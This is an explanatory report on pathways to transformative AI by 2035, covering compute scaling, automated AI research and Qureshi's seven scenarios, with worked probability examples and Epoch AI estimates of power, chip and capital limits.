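# Short timelines to transformative AI: scenarios led by compute, by recursive improvement, and by both

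## What do transformative AI, compute scaling and recursive improvement mean?

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. No system has done so yet, and forecasters disagree about whether one will within a few years or only after many decades. Most arguments for an early date rest on one of two mechanisms. Under compute scaling, developers would keep giving AI systems more computing power, which has steadily improved them so far. Under recursive improvement, AI systems would take over the work of AI researchers and so speed up AI development. *Pathways to short TAI timelines*, a 140-page study by Zershaaneh Qureshi that Convergence Analysis published in early 2025, sets out the case for and against both mechanisms. It also sketches seven scenarios with short timelines, which it defines as TAI arriving by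 2035.

### Transformative AI, AGI and superintelligence

TAI is defined by its effect on society. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI), the terms people most often confuse with it, are defined by level of ability. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses AGI for a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It uses ASI for a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and would do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

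Qureshi counts both AGI and ASI among the systems that could be transformative. But Genewein and colleagues allow that AGI might turn out to be a "normal technology" with an impact no larger than that of the internet or the smartphone, in which case it would not be TAI. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* argues against using AGI as the milestone because a set of narrow programs could change the world before any single system matches people at everything. It also calls AGI vague, since it is unclear whether the system has to surpass all humans, the top 10% or the median human.

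But the term TAI is also vague. Deciding whether a model could transform society takes judgement, unlike scoring it on an exam, so two careful people could disagree by years about when TAI arrives.

Qureshi describes TAI systems as *capable* of transforming society and dates them from their first appearance in a laboratory, setting aside deployment and diffusion. This separation makes sense because when a laboratory first has such a system depends on chips, data and research, while its wider effects also depend on prices, laws and how quickly firms reorganise their work. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about AI research. Even once AI can do the research as well and as cheaply as humans, humans may continue to do it because of regulation or slow diffusion. Slow uptake in offices would therefore be weak evidence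 about how capable the systems in laboratories are.

The laboratory date also matters more for recursive improvement, because a company can use a new model in its own research before selling it. The public may still be using an older model when recursive improvement is already under way. This makes the laboratory date the earlier deadline for governments.

### What compute does, and what makes it go further

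Compute means computing power, and AI companies use it in three ways. Training produces a model by adjusting its billions of internal numbers to fit large amounts of data. Running the finished model, called inference, produces the answers that customers pay for. Experiments are trial runs that researchers use to find out which ideas work. Final training runs can be a small part of a company's research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research compute for final training runs and 90% for experiments.

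These uses compete for the same chips, and their relative importance can shift. Around the end of 2024, results from OpenAI's o1 model were evidence that a system also performs better when it gets more compute while answering, so scaling now includes inference as well as training. If AI systems do research, the compute available for running them determines how many can work at once, so a laboratory with twice the inference compute could run twice as many AI researchers.

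Better methods let developers do more with the same chips. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability, so when it doubles, half the compute is enough. For example, Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of roughly 2.5 each year. Genewein and colleagues attribute gains of this kind mostly to many small changes, with few breakthroughs.

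It is much less clear how fast efficiency is growing at the frontier now. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from 1.5 to 3 times a year for initial training on large bodies of text, and from 3.5 to 10 times a year for all methods together. The study that gives the lowest figure finds 1.5 times a year for small models but 2.5 for frontier models, which would mean that there is no single rate. Outsiders also have only uncertain figures for the compute behind models released since 2024, so the estimates will be hard to reconcile without data from the companies.

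Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer that gets 5 times as many chips and makes its training methods 3 times as efficient has 15 times the effective compute, as if it had bought 15 times as many chips and kept its old methods. Genewein and colleagues calculate yearly growth for the whole field in the same way. Each year, hardware gives about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, spending on it grows about 2.5 times, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion, but an error in any of the three factors would also compound each year.

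Scaling laws are empirical curves relating a model's performance to the resources used to train it. Performance does not rise in proportion to those resources, so fifteen times the effective compute does not make a model fifteen times as capable. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early set of scaling laws in 2020. They found that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as its size, data and training compute grow, with each tenfold increase in compute removing a roughly constant fraction of the error. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind studied how best to divide compute between model size and data, and concluded that the two should grow at about the same rate. Since training compute is proportional to the product of the two, as Epoch AI explains, 100 times the compute calls for a model 10 times as large and 10 times as much data. Results like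 these gave developers a reason to pay for much bigger training runs, because they could estimate the gain beforehand.

"Law" is a slightly strong word for scaling laws, which summarise past measurements. Genewein and colleagues note cases in which the simple versions break down. Scaling laws also predict error on text far better than they predict any particular skill. A single ability may appear quite suddenly, even though average scores over many tasks tend to rise smoothly with scale.

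### From Good's ultraintelligent machine to automated research

The British mathematician Irving John Good made the founding argument for recursive improvement in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

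"Unquestionably" is too strong a word for what Good's premises support. They establish that the machine can design a better one, but not how long that takes or whether the next step takes more or less time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, popularised the later phrase "recursive self-improvement" in texts of 2001 and 2008 and may have coined it. In the scenario that he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made influential, one AI system improves itself so quickly that it surpasses the rest of the world combined, perhaps within weeks. Epoch AI considered this unlikely and preferred the term "recursive *technological* improvement", in which many AI systems speed up research in general and no single one gets far ahead of the others.

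Current usage falls between those two pictures. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026), published in TIME, reports that AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are racing to automate AI research. The "self" that improves is then a company's whole line of models. Qureshi calls this direct recursive improvement. In Qureshi's account, a developer builds AI systems that can do all or most of the work of a human researcher or engineer. It runs large numbers of them in parallel, which vastly increases the hours of work going into better AI. These systems help build a second generation that is better at AI research, and the second generation builds a third.

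Qureshi also describes indirect recursive improvement, which works through the rest of society. Better AI earns revenue that pays for more chips, improves the tools of science, and gives rival companies and states a reason to spend more. She holds that the direct loop would probably level off without these indirect effects, but not everybody agrees. In a software intelligence explosion, if one is possible, progress would keep speeding up through better software alone, without extra chips or revenue.

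### Three meanings of "recursive self-improvement"

People who argue about recursive self-improvement are often arguing about different events. Cunningham and colleagues found the term used for any technology that contributes to its own improvement. That definition would cover almost everything humans have ever made, so recursive self-improvement would have been under way for a long time. Favaro and Clark, writing in 2026, reserved the term for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Other writers mean feedback or acceleration and do not require full automation. Recursive self-improvement may never happen in these stricter senses.

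The economists therefore avoid the term where they can and define four others. The first two columns below paraphrase their definitions, and the third lists what is still undecided when a definition is met.

| Term | What has to be true | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | Some of a system's output today becomes an input to it tomorrow | Nearly everything: most technologies meet this condition |
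| R&D automatability | AI can, on its own, make technical improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost | Whether anyone replaces the humans, and whether progress speeds up |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI is enough to make progress speed up while outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, stop growing | How long the acceleration lasts |
| Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities go to infinity in a finite time | Whether any real system could come near this before hitting physical limits |

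Full automation of research does not by itself imply acceleration. If a laboratory replaced all its researchers with AI systems of equal skill and cost, research would at first continue at the same pace. Suppose the AI researchers need 12 months to double algorithmic efficiency, and that every doubling makes them twice as productive. If each further doubling takes three times as much work as the one before, the next two take 18 months and then 27, so progress slows down even though no humans are involved. If each further doubling takes only one and a half times as much work, the next two take 9 months and then a little under 7, so progress speeds up.

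In that faster case, if the ratio held for ever, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, which is an intelligence explosion in the strict sense. But the ratio would not hold for ever, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that some algorithms have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% of its potential can become at most twice as efficient. They expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and is then held back by whatever AI has not improved.

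Acceleration does not require full automation either. A human staff of constant size, working with ever better AI, could in principle be enough.

Three terms help explain when progress accelerates. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. The returns to research, which economists write as *r*, are the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. A low *r* means that ideas are quickly getting harder to find. A bottleneck is an input whose shortage limits progress no matter how much the other inputs increase. For example, if AI researchers were poor at judging which experiments to run, another million copies of them would not help much.

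### How researchers measure capability

Two measures are commonly used to tell whether AI progress is speeding up. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, into one score. Most benchmarks are useful only for a short time, because early models fail every problem and later ones solve them all, so a single benchmark cannot be used to compare models released years apart. The index uses the overlaps between benchmarks to place easy and hard ones on a common scale, a method called benchmark stitching. Chess ratings similarly use shared opponents to compare two players who have never played each other.

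The weakness of the ECI is that its points have no meaning outside the scale. A reader can't infer from a ten-point rise what new work a model can do. Cunningham and colleagues use the index in their calculations, but they need reports of how much AI helps engineers to estimate how much one point helps research.

The time horizon measures an AI system's ability by how long tasks take people. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, then has AI systems attempt the same tasks. For each system, METR fits a curve that shows the chance of success falling as tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the system has a 50% chance of success on this curve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's 50% time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people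 between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people; AI systems usually finish them much faster. The measure's main weakness is that it does not cover all two-hour jobs. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can mark the answers. Most real work depends on other people and on knowledge that can only be picked up on the job, which is why METR compares its human testers to new hires. A researcher writing for METR (2026) reported that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

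Measuring ability in units of time can also mislead, because a tenfold increase in task length doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The doubling time can therefore stay steady while the pace of improvement in the underlying ability changes.

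## Which scenarios lead to a short timeline, and what separates them?

In her study for Convergence Analysis, Qureshi derives five of her seven scenarios from a decision tree. Each fork is a question about the next ten years, and each path that ends with TAI by 2035 is a scenario. The other two scenarios are not in the tree because they rely on neither compute scaling nor recursive improvement.

Qureshi doesn't favour any of the seven scenarios, but she argues that people should be more confident in a short timeline because so many routes lead to one. Whether that follows depends on how the scenarios relate to one another, so it helps to go through the tree first.

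### The questions in the tree

The first question in the tree is whether compute scaling will hit a serious bottleneck within ten years. The answer is no only if two claims hold. Compute must remain the main driver of progress in large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, so that no other input runs short first. Developers must also be able to get enough compute for a training run at the scale TAI requires.

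Sceptics dispute both claims. Some expect data or algorithms to become the limit. LLMs long did badly on ARC, a set of puzzles meant to test reasoning about unfamiliar problems, which could mean they need new algorithms to become general enough. But Qureshi notes that OpenAI's o-series models had already weakened this evidence by the time she published. Other sceptics expect a shortage of money or electricity to slow the growth of compute, or think TAI may need more compute than anyone could assemble by 2035.

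The answer to the first question depends heavily on what counts as a "serious" bottleneck. Qureshi counts a world as free of serious bottlenecks even if data or algorithms cause trouble, as long as there are quick fixes, such as training models on data that other models generate. She also counts a switch from training compute to run-time compute as more scaling, except where chips are scarce, since both uses need them. Her definition makes the first question hard to answer until long afterwards, because nobody can be sure at the time which obstacles developers will get past quickly.

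If a serious bottleneck does appear, the next question is whether indirect recursive improvement removes it. If developers could no longer afford to scale, for example, revenue from their existing systems might pay for more chips. Revenue can solve a shortage of money but may not do much about a shortage of training data or good algorithms. The answer therefore depends on which bottleneck appeared, and the tree has no fork for that. Before the study, Qureshi told a reader of *Timelines to Transformative AI*, her earlier survey of published forecasts, that she hadn't yet spent much time on social and political feedback, another indirect loop.

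If the indirect loops are too weak, progress can continue only if direct recursive improvement starts in time. AI systems that only generate training data for their successors don't count as direct recursive improvement. Qureshi regards that as a much more restricted form of the same process.

The scenarios also differ in how strong the loop is. A moderate loop keeps progress at the rate it had before scaling stalled, while a strong loop pushes progress above that rate, either in a single jump or through continuous acceleration. Finally, the scenarios differ in how far away TAI is when the loop begins.

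Strength, starting date and distance fit into one inequality. Measure the distance to TAI in years of progress at the old pace. TAI then arrives by 2035 if:

average speed (old pace = 1) × years left until 2035 ≥ distance to TAI

Suppose automated research begins four years before the deadline. If TAI is four years away at the old pace, a moderate loop is just enough. If TAI is ten years away, progress has to average two and a half times the old pace. A threefold jump that fades back to normal after two years would produce only eight years' worth of progress (six in the first two years and two in the next two), so TAI would arrive after the deadline. Qureshi puts one-time jumps and sustained acceleration in the same category, but when TAI is many years away at the old pace, the difference between them could determine whether it arrives in time.

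The inequality also shows why she thinks a short timeline is hard to dispute if the loop starts early. With seven years left, even a moderate loop produces as much progress as seven years at the old rate. A sceptic who accepts such an early start has to show that the loop would soon stall or that TAI requires more progress than that, which is harder than denying the early start.

### The seven scenarios

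Two of Qureshi's scenarios are led by compute. In Straight Path, scaling the current kind of system keeps working, developers fix problems as they arise, and direct recursive improvement never begins. In Rising Tide, scaling stalls for a while, then resumes because of investment, better scientific tools or competition. Automated research may also start in this scenario, but TAI would arrive even without it.

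Straight Path is a narrower scenario than it looks, because it requires either that models become capable enough to transform society before they can do most of an AI researcher's work, or that developers hold back from using them for that work. Both are possible. For example, a system could change medicine or office work while remaining poor at choosing experiments. But AI research is mostly done on computers and is the work AI companies know best, so it would be odd if models learned to do it last.

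Automated research is the main driver of progress in New Spark and New Engine. Both begin with a bottleneck that the indirect loops fail to remove. In New Spark, a moderate automated research loop keeps progress at its old pace, which is enough for a short timeline only because TAI is already close. In New Engine, a strong loop makes progress faster than before, so the timeline can be short even if TAI is much further away.

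In Dual Engine, compute scaling never stalls and direct recursive improvement also starts, so automated researchers work with a growing supply of chips. As in New Engine, TAI can be far away when that improvement begins.

In the remaining two scenarios, developers adopt a new approach to AI development that produces TAI fairly quickly. The questions in the tree matter little for these scenarios, because TAI could still arrive by 2035 even if compute scaling stalled and automated research failed to start.

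| Led by | Scenario | Serious bottleneck to scaling? | Indirect loops lift it? | Direct recursive improvement starts? | Strength of the loop | Distance to TAI at its start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Straight Path | No | Not needed | No | – | – |
| Compute | Rising Tide | Yes | Yes | Possibly, but not needed | – | – |
| Recursive improvement | New Spark | Yes | No | Yes | Moderate | Near |
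| Recursive improvement | New Engine | Yes | No | Yes | Strong | Near or far |
| Both | Dual Engine | No | Not needed | Yes | Strong, together with scaling | Near or far |
| Neither | Two scenarios with a new approach to AI | Either | Either | Not needed | – | – |

Rising Tide is separate from Dual Engine because its feedback loop mainly adds compute, and AI systems never have to do the research themselves. The two could arguably be grouped together, since Rising Tide also needs a feedback loop to keep its timeline short.

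A scenario's label can differ from what people see happening, because it depends on what would have been enough to produce TAI. If investment lifted a bottleneck in 2029 and automated research took off in 2031, the tree would put that future under Rising Tide because the indirect loops came first, but it would look like Dual Engine to the people living through it.

Some pruning of this kind is unavoidable. Ten parameters with five values each would produce 9,765,625 scenarios, according to notes published by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. Even the five questions in Qureshi's tree, with two answers each, would give 32. She reduces these to five by dropping questions once their answers stop mattering and by keeping only the paths that end in TAI by 2035. She doesn't name the paths where TAI comes late or never, such as those where scaling stalls and automated research fails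 to start, or where a moderate loop starts but TAI is still far off.

### Other ways to divide the same futures

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues, describes four pathways from AGI to superintelligence: scaling, a new AI paradigm, recursive improvement, and collectives of AI agents that together become superintelligent. Qureshi's scenarios start earlier, from the systems of early 2025. If AGI is itself transformative, all of her scenarios end before any of the four pathways begins. The DeepMind report therefore can't confirm her timelines and can only suggest which mechanisms are worth separating.

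The DeepMind report gives paradigm shifts and collectives of agents their own pathways, but Qureshi's tree has no branch for either. She treats a paradigm shift partly as something that could be needed to get past a bottleneck and partly as the subject of her two extra scenarios. In her account, collectives are many copies of an automated researcher working in parallel, so they are part of direct recursive improvement. But a large collective might be transformative without improving any model. For example, a million well-organised copies of a competent office worker could change an economy even if none of them did AI research.

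Qureshi in turn separates scenarios that Genewein and colleagues merge. They treat growing investment as one of the factors behind effective compute, so Rising Tide would be part of their scaling pathway. They also don't draw a distinction like the one between New Spark and New Engine. In their account, recursive improvement mainly boosts growth that is already under way, and could in principle make it faster than exponential until some friction slows it. In New Spark, it only replaces a source of progress that has run out. People who think of recursive improvement only as a boost may overlook the possibility that AI companies automate much of their research and the pace of progress hardly changes.

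Genewein and colleagues describe another possibility that fits badly into Qureshi's tree. They estimate that even if investment stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would cut the compute cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost under a thousand dollars in ten years. In this scenario, which they call "Cognitive Industrialization", society might change enormously without further breakthroughs at the frontier, because existing abilities became cheap. Qureshi dates TAI from the first capable system in a laboratory, and it isn't obvious what that date would be here.

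*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, offers a third scheme, which sorts experts instead of futures. "Scaling maximalists" expect more compute and AI-assisted research to produce AGI soon. "Paradigm shift advocates" think deep learning, the basis of current systems, needs substantial new ideas. "Economic skeptics" may accept that AGI will come soon but expect the economy to change slowly.

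The RAND scheme puts scaling and automated research, the two forces that Qureshi carefully separates, in one camp. This may well describe opinion accurately, since many people who believe in one also believe in the other. It is less useful for working out what would happen if scaling stalled, because the scaling maximalists might then split. Some would expect automated research to continue without it, and others would no longer expect a short timeline. The RAND scheme also includes the speed at which AI spreads through the economy, which Qureshi deliberately leaves out.

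All of Qureshi's scenarios end in success. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, includes five scenarios that range from a new AI winter (a long slump in progress and funding) to an intelligence explosion. CFG built them using expert consultation and morphological analysis, a method of listing the possible values of each important factor and looking for combinations that fit together. It chose them partly for their diversity, so that governments could test policies against very different futures.

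That makes the CFG set better for testing policies and Qureshi's better for understanding how a short timeline could come about. Neither was designed to show probabilities, and a set that contains only short timelines can't be evidence that short timelines are common.

### Do many plausible routes make a short timeline likely?

A reader of the summary that Qureshi posted online objected that, without numbers, the study leaves many things "plausible", and that it is hard to say whether seven plausible scenarios add up to a likely outcome. Qureshi largely agreed. She had planned an appendix with a basic model, but her first attempt was "wildly sensitive to small changes in the values of each parameter" and didn't seem useful, so she left it out. She added that the study in its present form works better as a guide to the debate than as proof that short timelines are likely.

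We can still check the logic with made-up numbers. Suppose compute scaling has a 0.4 chance of meeting no serious bottleneck, in which case TAI has a 0.5 chance of arriving by 2035. If there is a bottleneck, investment has a 0.2 chance of removing it in time for TAI by 2035. In the remaining cases, automated research has a 0.5 chance of starting and, if it starts, a 0.6 chance of reaching TAI in time.

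| Branch | Calculation | Chance of TAI by 2035 | The same, if a shared assumption has a 0.7 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No serious bottleneck | 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Bottleneck, lifted by investment | 0.6 × 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.084 |
| Bottleneck, not lifted, research loop succeeds | 0.48 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.144 | 0.101 |
| Total | | 0.46 | 0.32 |

The branches' probabilities can be added because no two branches can happen together. (The four DeepMind pathways can run in parallel, so their probabilities can't be added this way.) The total is more than twice the 0.20 from the first branch alone. This is the sound part of Qureshi's argument. Someone who dismisses short timelines only because they doubt uninterrupted scaling overlooks what might happen after scaling stalls.

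The number of scenarios does not affect the total probability, however. The first branch covers both Straight Path and Dual Engine. Suppose automated research starts in half of the cases with no bottleneck, and TAI arrives in time with probability 0.7 if it starts and 0.3 if it doesn't. Dual Engine then has a probability of 0.14 and Straight Path 0.06, which still add up to 0.20. Splitting Dual Engine by which company gets there first could produce a dozen scenarios, each easy to imagine, without raising the total.

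A new scenario adds probability only if it covers futures previously counted as failures. Qureshi's two scenarios with a new approach to AI might do so. The chance that all three branches fail is 0.54, and if a new approach succeeded in one in twenty of those cases, the total chance of success would rise from 0.46 to 0.49.

Shared assumptions are a bigger problem than this. All the numbers above may depend on the assumption that the current approach, with improvements, can reach TAI at all. If the chance of that is 0.7, the probability of every branch shrinks by the same proportion and the total falls to 0.32. Having three branches doesn't help, because they all fail if the assumption is false. Five fully independent routes with a 20% chance each would give a 67% chance that at least one succeeds, but if a single shared fact decided all five, the chance would stay at 20%.

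The branches can also be linked by a cause that affects both. Sarma and colleagues describe a view on which current AI designs can't reach AGI and also can't invent the designs that would, so human researchers would have to make the breakthrough. On this view, if scaling fails for this reason, automated research will probably fail too. If the chance that the research loop starts after a bottleneck falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the total falls from 0.46 to 0.38. A stall caused by expensive electricity, by contrast, would be weak evidence about whether AI can do good research, although it might leave automated researchers short of chips for their experiments.

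The most important gap in the tree is that Qureshi asks whether there is a bottleneck but not what it is, and the value of every later branch depends on what it is. Splitting the first answer into shortages of money, power, data and ideas would make the tree longer and less tidy, but its probabilities would be easier to defend.

Making each of the five inputs in the example 0.1 less favourable to a short timeline lowers the total from 0.46 to 0.32, and making each 0.1 more favourable raises it to 0.60. Few people could honestly claim to know any of these inputs to within 0.1, so the example can't show whether TAI by 2035 is more likely than not.

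A model that produces dates can do much worse, because small differences compound. Suppose the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency in a research loop takes 12 months. Ten doublings take about 8 years if each takes 5% less time than the one before, and about 12 and a half years if each takes 5% more. A modest change in one uncertain number can therefore move the result from under ten years to over ten. Any model with a feedback loop is vulnerable to this problem, and Qureshi's abandoned model may have had it.

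### Weaknesses of the method

Sarma and colleagues at RAND find several weaknesses across AGI forecasting, including sensitivity to inputs. They write that modest changes to the biological estimates can shift the predicted date by decades in older models that estimate the compute needed for AGI by comparison with the brain. Single teams or individuals built most of the influential models, and nobody has systematically tried to reproduce their results or find errors in the code. The review is a broad synthesis of existing work with no new data, and the researchers disclose that language models did most of the drafting. Still, its main criticisms are hard to dispute, and readers can easily check them.

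The most basic complaint about AGI forecasters is that they have no track record of predicting AGI, because it has never arrived. Good results on short, well-defined questions may not carry over. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI timelines, in which expert forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed. Scenarios are also hard to score. If TAI hasn't arrived by 2035, Qureshi may still have been right to call her scenarios plausible, because plausible things often don't happen.

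Supporters of using scenarios say that spelling out the steps makes critics identify the step they reject. Sceptics reply that a chain of plausible steps can be implausible as a whole, and the arithmetic supports them. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance given the ones before, the chance of all ten happening is 35%. At 80% each, it is 11%. A detailed story such as *AI 2027*, which follows one path from the systems of 2025 to automated research and beyond, is therefore bound to be improbable overall, even if each step seems reasonable. Qureshi's scenarios suffer less from this because they are only a few sentences long in outline, but they also give critics less to examine, since "direct recursive improvement soon kicks in" could describe very different events.

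Agreement among forecasters is also weaker evidence than it looks. Forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, as the RAND review notes, so they can make the same mistakes. Forecasts also affect the timeline itself. Widespread belief in a short timeline brings in money and talent, which could shorten the real one, but it might equally provoke regulation that lengthens it. In Qureshi's terms, the forecast becomes part of an indirect loop. This makes it unusually hard to put a probability on Rising Tide, because investment depends on what investors believe about the outcome being forecast.

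Sarma and colleagues consider the evidence for trends in compute and capital investment robust, the evidence that scaling laws will continue less robust, and the evidence for predictions of specific years poor. In Qureshi's tree, the first fork therefore has the best data, at least on how fast compute can grow. The distance to TAI has the worst data, and both New Spark and any estimate of a date depend on that distance.

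## How far could more computing power alone take AI, and what would stop it?

In a scenario led by compute, compute has to remain the main driver of progress, and developers have to get enough of it in time. These are the two claims at the first fork of Qureshi's tree for Convergence Analysis. The supply claim is easier to check, because outsiders can count chips, power stations and money.

### The limits on supply

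Most arguments about supply go back to Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*. At that time, the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. Researchers measure compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a run performs, and GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030. That is ten thousand times GPT-4's compute, about the same jump in scale as from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

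Epoch AI later estimated that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. The largest training run it lists is for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The 2030 run would be 400 times larger, which would take a little over four years at fourfold growth a year.

For each physical limit, the 2024 study estimated the supply in 2030 and the largest training run that supply would allow. It counted chips in "H100 equivalents", named after the Nvidia processor that was then standard, and data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

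| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electric power across a network of US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delay | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

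Epoch AI expected power to run short first, then chips. On its most pessimistic assumptions, power would limit a training run to between a twentieth and a tenth of the 2030 target, while communication delay would limit only runs well above that target.

**Power.** The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s. The chips, cooling and other equipment needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, less precise arithmetic to save another factor of two, and runs to last three times as long, which spreads the energy over more days. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so it would rise only about 200-fold, to roughly 6 gigawatts.

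One company may not be able to get that much power. The study projected that US data centres would grow from about 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030, with 60 of those going to uses other than AI. If the best-supplied AI company had a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and put 80% of its share into a single run, the run would have about 8. That margin is thin, given how many guesses the calculation relies on. The 80% is also higher than normal, since Epoch AI has estimated that AI's power demand splits about equally between training, experiments and inference.

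By 2026 the largest sites drew about one gigawatt. Amazon's New Carlisle campus for Anthropic has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a running list of its findings, noted in September 2026 that the record for one site was doubling every ten months. If that continues, the record will grow from 1.1 to 6 gigawatts in about two years.

Supplying electricity to a data centre takes longer than building one. Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build a gigawatt data centre in two years or less, but the most recent US power stations above 3 gigawatts took around five years, according to the 2024 study. The study also described a dispute in which two utilities tried to cap the power Amazon could take directly from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, because they thought the deal avoided the shared costs of the grid. Epoch AI thinks a company willing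 to pay for new gas or solar plants would need three to five years' notice. On that estimate, a decision made at the end of 2026 would deliver power between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031.

**Chips and memory.** Newer chips do more work per watt, so computing capacity has grown faster than power use. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025. According to Epoch AI, the record computing capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. When its analysts varied the data to reflect their uncertainty, the yearly growth ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold.

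The current record holder is Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI expected it to reach about 1.1 million H100 equivalents in July 2026. If those chips ran for 100 days at 40% of their maximum speed, they would perform about 7.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 15 times Grok 4's training compute. The 2030 run would need 27 times as much compute as that. Reaching it would take just under three years at 3.3-fold annual growth and about four at 2.3-fold, so 2030 is only just feasible at the slower rate.

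Epoch AI expects no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It then expects a return to trend around the end of that year, as sites in Cedar Rapids and at Meta's Hyperion campus open. A year without a new record for site size would therefore not show that scaling had ended. The owner of a record-sized site may also split its chips between many jobs, so the site's size does not prove that a record-sized training run took place.

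In 2024 the shortages were in advanced packaging, which joins the components of an AI chip, and in high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the processor with data. Epoch AI thought manufacturers' expansion plans would be enough. It estimated that the 2030 run would need roughly 20 to 40 million H100 equivalents. The whole industry had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025.

The share of the world's AI chips that a run using 30 million H100 equivalents would need depends on how fast output grows. According to Epoch AI, the capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI also sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. If the world's stock of AI chips grew 2.5-fold a year until the end of 2029, it would reach nearly 800 million H100 equivalents, and the run would use 4% of it.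 At 1.5-fold growth, the stock would reach only about 100 million, and the same run would need 30% of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's stock in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

Chip output showed no sign of collapsing in late 2026. Between the second and third quarters, Broadcom doubled the computing power it shipped in the processors it makes with Google, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. But chips were still scarce. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that customers' demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. This shortage makes it expensive to reserve chips for a long training run.

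**Capital.** The 2024 study did not consider whether companies would pay for the extra computing power, but so far they have. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from 2025, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. According to Epoch AI, AI data centres, hardware and networking made up 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice their share before the AI boom.

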